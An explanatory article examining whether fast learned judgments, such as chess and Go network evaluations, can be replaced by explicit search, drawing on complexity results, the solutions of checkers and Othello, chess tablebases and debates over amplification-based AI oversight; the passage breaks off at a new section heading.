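# The exponential cost of replacing learned evaluation with explicit search

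## Learned judgment, explicit search and what exponential cost means

A trained neural network or an experienced person can often judge a chess position, a photograph or a set of symptoms at once, without listing reasons. Such a judgment is a *learned evaluation*. An *explicit substitute* is a procedure of stated steps that should reach the same judgment without anyone having to trust the learned one. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, explicit substitutes exist in principle but take exponentially many steps, too many for anyone to carry out. If the argument is right, it limits several proposed methods for supervising AI systems, because they depend on people checking an AI's judgment piece by piece.

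### One chess position, two ways of judging it

In chess, a fortress is a position where the side with less material can hold a draw because the stronger side has no way to break in. Fortresses are difficult for programs that rely on *search*, which means trying moves and replies to work out their consequences case by case. The stronger side can shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves, and the material count still favours it at every depth. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which only king to g7 keeps the draw. The paper's network, CF-240M, picks that move and rates the position as drawn without any search.

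In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) describe how to build such a network. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict those estimates. Given a board and a candidate move, the network outputs probabilities over 128 equal intervals between a 0% and a 100% chance of winning. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest expected value, without examining the opponent's replies.

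The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess. A 400-point lead in Elo means expected odds of ten to one. The same network rated only 2299 against other programs, so its "grandmaster level" depends a good deal on its opponents. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2100 using a single pass through the network per move. Five games against one strong amateur are weak evidence of grandmaster-level play, but they do show that the network can play competently without search.

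The explicit alternative is to play every line to its end, mark each end as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards, giving each position the best result that the side to move can force. Together, these lines form the *game tree*. With b legal moves per turn and d turns, the tree has about bᵈ lines. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, put the average for chess at 35 moves per turn and 80 turns, counting each player's move as a turn. That gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³ lines. A computer that finished a billion lines a second would need roughly 10¹⁰⁷ years.

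Those figures describe a whole game. A fortress usually arises late, when fewer pieces are on the board, but ten possible moves per turn over forty turns would still give 10⁴⁰ lines. Programs can also save work because many lines pass through the same positions. Allis estimated that chess has about 10⁵⁰ positions, which is far fewer than the number of lines but still too many for a program to store.

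### Exponential and polynomial growth

*Polynomial cost* grows as a fixed power of a problem's size, while *exponential cost* is multiplied by a fixed factor each time the size increases by one. The two can be similar for small problems, as the columns for d³ and 2ᵈ show at ten turns.

| Turns (d) | d³ | 2ᵈ | 35ᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | 7.6 × 10³⁰ |
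| 40 | 64,000 | about 1 trillion | 5.8 × 10⁶¹ |
| 80 | 512,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹²³ |

Doubling the number of turns, d, multiplies d³ by eight but squares 35ᵈ. Because of this exponential growth, a machine a thousand times faster can search a chess tree only about two turns deeper in the same time.

### Complexity classes, worst cases and typical cases

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as finding the cheapest set of cables to connect all the towns on a map. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports a new algorithm for this problem whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the map.

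**NP** contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and the question is whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Checking one setting is easy, but with n variables there are 2ⁿ settings to try. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

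**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding who wins Hex on a board of any given size is one such problem. A game of Hex cannot have more moves than the board has cells, so a program can search the game tree one line of play at a time and keep only the current line in memory. **EXPTIME** contains the problems solvable in exponential time. These include chess generalised to boards of any size, for which mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists.

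Each class includes the ones before it. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, but whether P equals NP was still open in November 2026, when Aaronson put the chance that they differ at 96%. His estimate had fallen that year after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs truly exponential time, and rose slightly after a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any fixed exponential, and OpenAI announced a similar result that month.

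These theorems describe how computation grows as problems become arbitrarily large, and the amount needed for a problem of practical size can be quite different. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every setting only for inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it is still exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Similarly, ordinary chess is a single finite problem with a fixed board, so a theorem about boards of growing size does not directly determine how much computation it needs.

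The classes also describe the *worst case*, the hardest input of a given size. The *typical case*, meaning the inputs that occur in practice, may be far easier. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, notes that good tools now often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems, including route planning and satisfiability, whereas a cartoon in a 1979 textbook treated NP-completeness as a respectable reason to give up. An explicit procedure that needs exponential computation in the worst case may therefore be usable on the questions people ask.

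### Why AI oversight needs checkable steps

Developers commonly train AI systems on human demonstrations or human ratings. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) observe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that this fails when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. One response is *factored cognition*, which means solving a problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent questions, each answered by someone who knows little of the whole. The research organisation Ought explains the idea in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and reply instantly. If each copy can call on 100 more, the number of helpers also grows exponentially with the number of layers, from 10,000 at two layers to 10 billion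 at five.

*Amplification* means answering a question with the help of many calls to a model, as the person in the thought experiment does with the copies. *Distillation* means training a new model to give the amplified answers directly. Christiano and colleagues propose alternating the two, so that solutions to easier questions provide the training signal for harder ones. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this process to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. AlphaGo Zero chooses each move with 1,600 steps of search, guided by one learned function that suggests moves and another that predicts the winner. Training then teaches the move function to predict what the search will choose, which makes the next search stronger.

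In another proposal, *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them, so the judge follows one line of dispute instead of checking the whole tree. All these proposals assume that a hard judgment can be broken into pieces that people, or models people have reason to trust, can handle.

### The argument and its premises

Christiano tested that assumption in public. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018) he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. In the discussion the researcher Wei Dai raised the case of creative insight, where a solution comes to mind after long thought. People have no introspective access to the heuristics that guided their thinking, Dai wrote, so they cannot break the task down along those lines. Brute-force search remains, and it would be exponentially expensive. Put generally, the argument runs as follows:

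1. A learned evaluation is fast. The network or the expert gives a verdict in seconds or less.
2. An overseer who does not trust that verdict needs a substitute whose steps people can check.
3. Neither the network nor the expert can report the heuristics behind the verdict, so the substitute must work through the cases instead.
4. The number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
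5. The substitute is therefore possible in principle and infeasible in practice.

The first premise is true only after training. Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest networks on 15.3 billion move scores, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to produce. The networks' quick judgments therefore depend on a great deal of earlier search. That search is done only once, though, while the overseer would have to search again for every new question.

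The third premise is more doubtful because it assumes that working through the cases is the only alternative to reporting the heuristics. An overseer might accept at least three substitutes, and only one of them requires the exponential amount of work that the argument describes.

### Three substitutes and two standards

An overseer could write out the learned computation itself, since a network is a finite list of arithmetic operations. For the 270-million-parameter chess network, at about one multiplication per parameter for each of the 79 symbols in its input, rating one move takes some 21 billion multiplications. A person doing one a second would need nearly 700 years. The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the network's size and does not depend on the 10¹²³ lines of chess. Checking the arithmetic confirms that the network computed its verdict correctly from its parameters,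 but not that the verdict is right.

Or the overseer could *rebuild the verdict from stated rules and evidence*, as a chess teacher does when showing that the attacker in a fortress has no square to enter by. Allis describes how this worked for Connect Four, which has a tree of about 10²¹ lines. James Allen solved the game in 1988 by brute-force search, using 300 hours of computing time. Allis's program, Victor, combined search with rules about the board, and after improvements needed less than 25 hours on comparable hardware. It could also show why a position was won. But this approach works only if such rules exist and someone finds them. Allis also notes that Marion Tinsley, then the world checkers champion, knew many positions whose value a program could establish only by looking 50 or more turns ahead. At Allis's figure of 2.8 moves per turn for checkers, 50 turns make about 10²² lines.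 Where a rule is missing, the overseer has to search instead, and the number of lines grows exponentially with depth.

The remaining option is to *search all cases*, and the figure of 10¹²³ applies only to this option. Calling all three options "making the judgment explicit" implies that the other two need as much computation as exhaustive search, when they may need much less.

The argument is also vague about whether the substitute must give an exact answer, which in chess means the result with perfect play from both sides, or only an answer as good as the learned judge's. The learned judge does not give exact answers. The network of Ruoss and colleagues solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish, allowed a twentieth of a second per move, solved 99.8% and rated about 400 points higher in a tournament between the programs. A modest search can therefore match the learned judge.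 Stockfish does rely partly on a small neural network to score the positions where its search stops, so an overseer who rejects all learned evaluation could not simply use Stockfish instead. But the comparison shows that the two standards differ, and proofs that perfect play takes a lot of computation do not establish that matching a fallible judge does too.

Christiano's reply to Dai relied on this gap. He pointed out that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, faces an exponentially large tree as well. It explores a small part of the tree, trains a model to imitate the result, and uses that model at the ends of the next, deeper search. William Saunders explained how amplification could do the same by learning on short problems which branches are worth pursuing, then using that knowledge to cut down the search on longer ones.

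Dai doubted that the knowledge would carry over. Suppose a model must find a string of zeros and ones that passes some test, and has learned to guess the first digit from the question. To solve a longer problem, it gives one copy of itself the strings that start with 0 and another copy those that start with 1. Guessing the first digit no longer helps either copy, because that digit is already fixed, and each still faces a full search. Saunders suggested first asking a copy how likely each half is to contain a solution, which a model could learn to answer quickly. He conceded that this improves the average running time but not the worst case, and that imperfectly learned heuristics might bring alignment problems of their own. Under this scheme, the search is feasible only if the overseer relies on learned estimates of where to look, which again come without stated reasons.

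## Proofs that generalised chess and Go need exponential time

The argument's fourth premise is that working through all the lines of play takes exponentially long because there are exponentially many of them. A shortcut might still avoid working through them. Theorems from the early 1980s rule out any fast shortcut for chess and Go, provided that the board can grow and the answer must always be right.

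### From a fixed board to an n-by-n board

An ordinary board has a fixed size, so there is no growth in solving time to measure. Lichtenstein and Sipser, in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980), point out that a big enough table could in principle list a winning strategy for Go on a 19-by-19 board. A program with that table would only have to look up its move. Theorists therefore keep the rules but give the board n rows and n columns, and ask how the time needed to determine the winner grows with n. The input can be any position, including one that no real game would reach.

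Generalised chess needs a rule for how many pieces belong on larger boards, because the standard rules cover only the 8-by-8 board. Demaine (2001), in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, describes the version that Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used in 1981. Each side has one king, and the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow as a fractional power of n on an n-by-n board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding who can force checkmate from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an exponential-time program can decide it, and that a polynomial-time program can translate any other problem in EXPTIME into a chess position whose winner gives the answer.

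A polynomial-time method for this game would therefore solve everything in EXPTIME in polynomial time. That is impossible because a program with exponential time can simulate any polynomial-time program on that program's own text and return the opposite answer, so it computes something that no polynomial-time program computes. This holds whether or not P equals NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned only 3-SAT, does not affect it either. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the new algorithm gives nothing new even for some other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

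### How the length of a game decides its class

Lichtenstein and Sipser proved a weaker result for Go in 1980, showing that the game is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as difficult as every problem in PSPACE. They could not show that it belongs to PSPACE, because they had no proof that every game ends within a polynomial number of moves.

A program that searches one line of play at a time has to store that line, so the memory it needs depends on how long a game can last. In Othello each move fills a square, so a game lasts at most n² − 4 moves and the line fits in polynomial memory. In chess the pieces can move back and forth, and a game can last exponentially many moves without repeating a position. A program can still finish in exponential time if it lists positions instead of lines. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements. The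 program first marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost one, and as lost if every move leads to a won one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

| Generalised game | Limit on the length of play | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | one move per cell | PSPACE-complete |
| Othello | n² − 4 moves | PSPACE-complete |
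| Checkers | polynomial limit on moves between captures | PSPACE-complete |
| Checkers | none | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess | polynomial limit on moves | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess | none | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go, positions without ko | none proved | PSPACE-hard |
| Go, with ko | none | EXPTIME-complete |

In 1983 James Storer proved that generalised chess with a move limit is PSPACE-complete. This version is closer to tournament chess, where a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein had to drop that rule to prove that generalised chess needs exponential time. Storer's version needs more than polynomial time only if P and PSPACE differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

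In Go, a *ko* is a spot where the two players could capture and recapture single stones forever, and the ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. In 1983, J. M. Robson used positions with many kos to prove that Go under the Japanese form of this rule is EXPTIME-complete. Lichtenstein and Sipser's positions contain no kos.

### From a logical formula to stones on a board

Lichtenstein and Sipser start from a contest over a logical formula. One player, ∃, sets some of the true-or-false variables and wants the formula to be true. The other, ∀, sets the rest and wants it to be false. For example, if the formula is "(a or b) and (a or not b)" and ∃ sets a before ∀ sets b, ∃ wins by making a true. Deciding who wins such contests in general is PSPACE-complete.

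The proof first turns the contest into a path game called *generalised geography*. Two players extend a path along the arrows of a graph, never reusing a node, and whoever cannot move loses. Each variable becomes a diamond. The path enters at the top, and the player who sets that variable sends it down the "true" side or the "false" side. After the last diamond, ∀ picks one of the formula's bracketed clauses as a challenge, and ∃ answers with a term from that clause. An arrow then leads back to the side of the diamond that stands for the term:

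- If the path went down that side earlier, the term is true. The node there is already used, so ∀ has no move and loses.
- If the path went down the other side, the term is false. ∀ steps onto the unused node, the only way on is the used node at the bottom of the diamond, and ∃ loses.

In the example, ∃ sends the path down the true side of a. Both clauses contain a, so whichever clause ∀ picks, ∃ heads back to that side and ∀ has no legal move.

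Lines of stones on a board cannot cross, so the next step replaces each crossing of arrows with a small group of nodes that leaves the winner unchanged. T. Schaefer and an anonymous referee designed this group.

The last step builds the graph out of stones. In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The constructed position contains a white group so large that its survival decides the game. Black has almost surrounded it, and White can save it only by breaking out through one gap and connecting it to a group with two eyes. The gap leads into a network of stones, with a channel for each arrow in the graph and a junction for each node. White plays the role of ∀ and Black plays the role of ∃.

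At a junction where White chooses the direction, four moves are forced. White plays towards the left or right channel, Black blocks the other way out, White extends, and Black blocks again. If White starts elsewhere, Black wins within two moves. If Black fails to block, White captures three stones and escapes. The junctions on the sides of the diamonds also record earlier choices. When play passes down through one of them, it leaves a white stone and a black stone there. If play later reaches a junction from the side, Black wins if those stones are present and White wins if they are not.

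Black can therefore win the Go position exactly when ∃ can win the contest over the formula. A fast program for Go could decide every such formula, and so could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The hard positions are artificial mazes, and Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledge that their result has no direct bearing on play from an empty board. In Hex, deciding arbitrary positions is PSPACE-complete, but John Nash proved with a short argument that the first player wins from an empty board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place one stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show how to play, and Demaine lists finding an efficient winning strategy as an open problem.

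### Nim has more lines than chess and an easy rule

Fraenkel (2006) argues from the game nim that the number of possible lines, a common explanation for the difficulty of chess, does not account for it. In nim, players take turns removing any number of tokens from one heap, and whoever takes the last token wins. Nim is easier than chess, yet ten heaps of 20 tokens allow more than 10¹⁹⁰ lines even if the players remove only one token at a time, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess.

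Yet a short calculation gives the winner. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move loses if every column has an even number of ones and wins otherwise. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by cutting the heap of 3 down to 1. The rule works because any move from an all-even position makes some column odd, while a player who faces an odd column can always make every column even again. The player who keeps doing this takes the last token. With ten equal heaps, every column is even, so the player to move loses.

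This rule is an explicit substitute in the argument's sense, and it makes the 10¹⁹⁰ lines irrelevant. Small changes to a game can decide whether such a rule is available. Demaine describes a PSPACE-complete game in which two players claim the points of a network, one trying to join two marked points and the other trying to prevent this. If the players claim the connections instead, a polynomial-time method finds the winner.

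Dividing a game into easy parts does not guarantee an easy rule for finding the winner either. Nim splits into heaps, and the column count combines them into an answer for the whole game. Late in a game of Go, the board can split into separate regions, each with a game tree small enough to solve. David Wolfe proved in 2001 that deciding who wins the whole game is still PSPACE-hard, because the players must choose which region to play in next. An overseer who hopes to split a judgment into small questions therefore also needs a way to combine the answers with little computation.

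Fraenkel thinks chess is unlikely to have a rule like nim's, and his main evidence is that n-by-n chess is EXPTIME-complete. This theorem is better evidence than the number of lines of play because it covers every possible method.

### Exact networks face the same limit

None of these results establishes how many steps chess on 64 squares needs. If generalised chess needed 2ⁿ steps on an n × n board, for example, the ordinary board would need only 256. Explicit search has solved checkers on its ordinary board, although the generalised game is EXPTIME-complete.

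Under these theorems, learning also has no advantage over search. If a polynomial-time procedure could take any n and produce a network that judged every n-by-n chess position correctly, then building and running the network would solve generalised chess in polynomial time, which is impossible. Both learning and search need exponential time if they must be right on every position. The theorems do not cover networks or searches that are sometimes wrong.

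### Learned weights as advice

The hypothetical developer had to build each network quickly, but real developers can use vast amounts of computation to train a network and then use the same one for every position. *Turing machines that take advice* (Lipton and Karp, 1982) studies a model that fits this. *Advice* is a string prepared beforehand for each input size n. It can depend on n but not on the particular position, and the computation needed to prepare it does not count. The class **P/poly** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. Boston University's *Lecture Notes 13* describes the same class in terms of circuits, with a different circuit for each input length.

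A trained network's weights resemble such advice, since one file serves every position on the 8-by-8 board. The limit on length is essential because, according to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, exponentially long advice makes every problem easy by listing all the answers.

Nobody has proved that polynomial advice is too little to solve every EXPTIME problem in polynomial time. A perfect chess network of polynomial size could still exist for every n, although no polynomial-time procedure could produce these networks. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, recall Albert Meyer's theorem that if polynomial advice were enough, EXPTIME would equal Σ₂P, the class of questions of the form "is there a short x such that every short y passes an easy test?"

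In chess, x could be the network and y a position. Suppose the network labels each position as drawn, or as won or lost in a stated number of moves. If every label is consistent with the labels of the positions one move later, all the labels are correct. A network with any wrong label must therefore be inconsistent at some position, and that position is enough to prove the network wrong.

A later theorem strengthens Meyer's. If EXPTIME had polynomial advice, every question in it would have a short proof that a program using random numbers could check in polynomial time. This counts against the original argument, at least for exact judges, because if small, perfect networks existed for chess on every size of board, their verdicts would also have proofs that could be checked quickly, though someone would still have to find those proofs. The theorem does not cover networks that make mistakes.

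The known limits on advice apply only to classes somewhat larger than EXPTIME. Ren and Williams note that one such class, whose programs can also check exponentially long proofs using random numbers, has been known since 1998 to contain problems outside P/poly. They prove a much stronger bound, but also for a class with more power than ordinary exponential time.

Whether EXPTIME lies inside P/poly was apparently still open in early December 2026. A proof that it does would also prove P ≠ NP, because EXPTIME would then equal Σ₂P. If P equalled NP, Σ₂P would equal P, which cannot equal EXPTIME. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), dated 3 December, describes P versus NP as unsolved.

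Proving that it does not would require showing that every set of weights of polynomial size fails. The post describes the same obstacle to proving P ≠ NP and offers no good approach to it. The AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November do not remove the obstacle. They concern circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary circuits, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) finds no technique in them for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson was more hopeful that a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon, but such a proof alone would not settle whether advice can make generalised chess easy.

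## Checkers and Othello, solved by explicit search

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and seven colleagues used explicit search to prove that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw on the standard board. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, did the same for standard Othello. Experts had long expected both results, and both games already had strong programs, but those programs relied on evaluations that could be wrong. Proving the results took a search of about 10¹⁴ positions for checkers and 10¹⁸ for Othello.

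### Weak and strong solutions

*Weakly solving* a game means determining the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. *Strongly solving* it means determining the result for every position that can arise. Checkers and Othello have only been weakly solved. The checkers proof may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, and Takizawa does not guarantee that the Othello program will exploit one. A learned evaluation can score any position, so only a strong solution fully replaces it.

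Strong solutions exist for smaller games. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, reports that in 2002 John Romein and Henri Bal computed the best move in all 889 billion positions of the board game awari. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) presents a strong solution for Connect Four.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, proposes a compromise in which every position that can arise is solved as long as at least one player makes no mistakes. Takizawa solved 6-by-6 Othello in this sense. An attempt to list every reachable position on the same board ran out of storage after 4 × 10¹² positions.

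### Alpha-beta pruning

Both proofs relied on *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Suppose Black has two moves, White has two replies to each, and the game then ends. Each number is Black's final lead in discs.

| Black's move | White's first reply | White's second reply | Result with White's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +6 | +4 |
| B | +2 | +8 | +2 |

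A program that starts with A checks both replies and finds that Black can guarantee a lead of 4. It then checks White's first reply to B, which holds Black to 2. B is therefore worse than A whatever the other reply leads to, so the program skips the +8 and finishes after checking three of the four endings. If it had started with B, it would have needed to check all four.

The saving grows with depth. To prove that Black can get at least 4, a program needs only one good move at each of Black's turns but must cover every White reply. To prove that Black can get no more than 4, it needs only one good reply at each of White's turns but must cover every Black move. In both halves of the proof, the number of lines multiplies by b only on every other turn, so a tree with bᵈ lines shrinks to roughly its square root, bᵈᐟ².

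Alpha-beta pruning reaches its best case only if the program tries the best move first every time. Doing so reliably would require already knowing the best moves, so real programs guess the order from a quick evaluation or a shallow search. Even in the best case, the number of lines grows exponentially with depth. For chess, 35⁸⁰ lines would become 35⁴⁰, or about 10⁶².

Pruning greatly reduced the work needed to solve checkers. Tournament games start with one of roughly 300 three-move sequences, and Schaeffer's team had to solve only 19 of them. Once the team had proved that one of Black's seven possible first moves leads to a draw, it needed to find only one White reply to each of the other six that stops Black from winning. It did not have to determine whether those six moves draw or lose, because the game is a draw either way.

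### Checkers from both ends

The team worked both backwards from the end of the game and forwards from the start. The backward part used *retrograde analysis*, the backward labelling of positions that also decides n-by-n chess in exponential time. The team labelled all 120 positions with one piece, then the 6,972 with two, where any capture leads to a one-piece position already in the table, and continued upwards by number of pieces. By 2005 the database held every position with ten or fewer pieces, 3.9 × 10¹³ in all, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

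The forward search tried moves and replies from the opening. Whenever a line got down to ten pieces, the program looked up the result and stopped searching that line. Lines reached ten pieces quickly because checkers players must capture when they can.

Neither a database of positions nor forward search would have been feasible alone. Checkers has 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the team estimated that a database of them all would fill about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression. For forward search alone, it assumed a 70-turn game with 23 forced captures and eight possible moves on each of the other 47 turns. That makes 8⁴⁷ lines of play, or about 3 × 10⁴². Perfect alpha-beta pruning would reduce them to about 10²¹, which would still have taken more than a lifetime to search on the computers of 2007.

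The forward search could stop when it reached the database, so the team needed to search only about 10¹⁴ positions in addition to those in the database. Together, the search and the database covered fewer than one in three million of the game's positions. An exact answer therefore took far less computation than either the number of lines of play or the number of positions would suggest.

### Othello in three stages

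Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, too many for the same kind of database to help much. Takizawa instead worked forwards in stages, using a strong Othello program called Edax.

1. An Othello board starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares in which the player can move, counting symmetrical ones once. Edax judged each for ten seconds, and for longer if the score was close to a draw.
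2. An alpha-beta search over those scores selected 2,587 positions. If the predicted results for these were all correct, the starting position had to be a draw.
3. Takizawa extended the search from those positions down to 36 empty squares, which produced 1.5 billion positions, and had Edax solve each of them to the end of the game. When an exact result differed from the estimate, the program worked out which further positions it needed and solved those too.

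All 2,587 predictions proved correct. Edax searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, about a billion for each position it solved. For most of the work, it needed to determine only whether a position was a win, a draw or a loss, not the exact margin of victory, and this allowed more pruning.

### Fallible evaluation chose what to prove

Takizawa used Edax's quick evaluations to choose which 2,587 positions to prove. Among positions with equal scores, Takizawa preferred those that appear often in a collection of 61,549 human games.

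The checkers proof used evaluation in a similar way. Chinook, the team's playing program, scored each position it could not yet resolve. The software managing the proof first treated scores above some threshold as wins and scores equally far below zero as losses, then completed a proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold, which reopened some of those positions, and repaired the proof. When the threshold reached the value of an actual win, no assumptions were left. The team also gave the software a line of play that human experts considered best, so it would start in a relevant part of the tree.

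Explicit search still relied on fallible evaluation in both games. But a bad score could only waste time, by sending the search to the wrong position or making it try moves in a poor order. It could not turn an unproved result into a proved one. An overseer can therefore use a learned judgment to guide a search without trusting that judgment. In the scheme that Saunders suggested to Dai, by contrast, learned estimates decide which branches get little or no attention, so an error can change the answer.

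Müller, who also worked on the checkers proof, describes networks trained specifically for this role. A *proof cost network* estimates how much work it will take to prove a position, and the search first tries the options with the lowest estimates. It has helped solve some openings of Killall Go, a variant in which one side tries to stop the other from keeping any stones alive. But a network takes much longer to run than a simple scoring function, which Müller sees as the main obstacle to using deep learning in solvers.

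### The cost of confirming clear advantages

Unlike a playing program, which can ignore moves that look hopeless, a solver must, as Müller points out, consider every move by the losing side, so it must deal with huge numbers of positions that would almost never occur in play. To prove that Black cannot do better than draw, it must refute Black's blunders as well as Black's good moves, and blunders lead to lopsided positions.

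Takizawa sorted the Othello work by Edax's estimated scores and found that much of it went into positions where the estimate already gave one side a clear advantage. Accepting those estimates would have saved a lot of computation and might well have given the same final result, but Takizawa rejects this as a "pseudo-solution". Some of the lopsided positions also took unexpectedly long to solve, and Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation has large, systematic errors in positions unlikely to appear in real games.

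A good part of the computation was therefore needed only for certainty, including in cases where the quick judgment was probably right. An overseer who could tolerate occasional errors might avoid much of it. Skipping it would be riskier if the unusual cases mattered, because a trained evaluation is least reliable on positions unlike those it was trained on.

### Proofs too long for people to check

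Every step in these proofs is explicit, but a person checking one position per second would need about three million years to go through the forward search for checkers. The stored proof is much smaller, with about 10⁷ positions, and the team could trim it to 3.3 million. It leaves out the searches that connect its last positions to the database, so when a user asks about one of those positions, the program searches again, which took about two minutes in 2007.

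People who accept the results are therefore trusting software and hardware instead of an evaluation. Schaeffer's team had some of its computations independently repeated. Takizawa ran most of the Othello work on error-correcting memory. Delorme (2023), who wrote Edax, approved Takizawa's changes to it in *Othello is solved (weakly)* and is "pretty sure" that its endgame solver is correct. This is good evidence, but it does not prove that the program has no bugs.

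### How far chess has got

Nobody has solved chess, but retrograde analysis has produced *tablebases*, which give the exact result of every position with only a few pieces, except those where castling is still possible. The sizes below are for the widely used Syzygy tables, and the piece counts include both kings.

| Pieces | Combinations of pieces | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 145 | about 1 gigabyte |
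| 6 | 365 | about 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 1,001 | about 18 terabytes |
| 8 | 2,520 | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

Each extra piece in a chess tablebase multiplies the storage by roughly 100, so storage grows exponentially even though the board stays the same size. A supercomputer at Moscow's Lomonosov University completed the first seven-piece set in 2012. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later finished the first free one, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. It holds 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions, about ten times as many as the checkers database. A single combination of eight pieces can have more positions than the entire checkers database. Kirill Kryukov, posting in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), counted 8.7 × 10¹³ for the largest.

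In May 2026, de Man, who posts as syzygy, released a program that can build eight-piece tables on a powerful but ordinary computer (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). The table for four knights against two rooks took 5 hours and 40 minutes, but most others are far bigger. A full set would take many decades on one machine, and de Man does not expect one before the end of 2030. In the same discussion, Koistinen (2026) offered to store the 2 to 3 petabytes and planned an attempt of his own.

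The discussion also shows that exhaustive computation can produce errors. For five knights against a queen, de Man's program and an earlier one by Marc Bourzutschky found the same number of legal positions. But their counts of wins for White with White to move, nearly 100 billion, differed by 459, so at least one count was wrong.

Part of the eight-piece set has become available long before the rest. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from February 2026, presents tables by Bourzutschky for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose result is already available, so the tables can be built without most of the other eight-piece endgames. They contain 5 × 10¹⁴ positions, 1.3% of all those with eight pieces, but cover about half of the eight-piece endgames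 that players reach.

Those answers sometimes reveal errors in expert play. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, only one bishop move would have held the draw on move 66. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, but the tables now give the move at once. A position from a drawn 1976 game between Petrosian and Korchnoi is a win for White, though the win is difficult to find even with an engine.

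However, exact answers add little to the strength of a modern engine. *Tablebase suggestion* reports a test of 50,000 fast games in which Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them finished about one Elo point apart, within the margin of error.

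## Chess and Go engines with more or less search

The solvers of checkers and Othello searched until their results no longer depended on any evaluation. A program that only has to play well can stop much earlier. It searches some moves ahead, uses a learned evaluation to score the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best scores. A programmer can change the amount of search while keeping the evaluation fixed, or the reverse, so matches between such programs measure how much extra search is needed to make up for a weaker evaluation.

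### How a network guides the search

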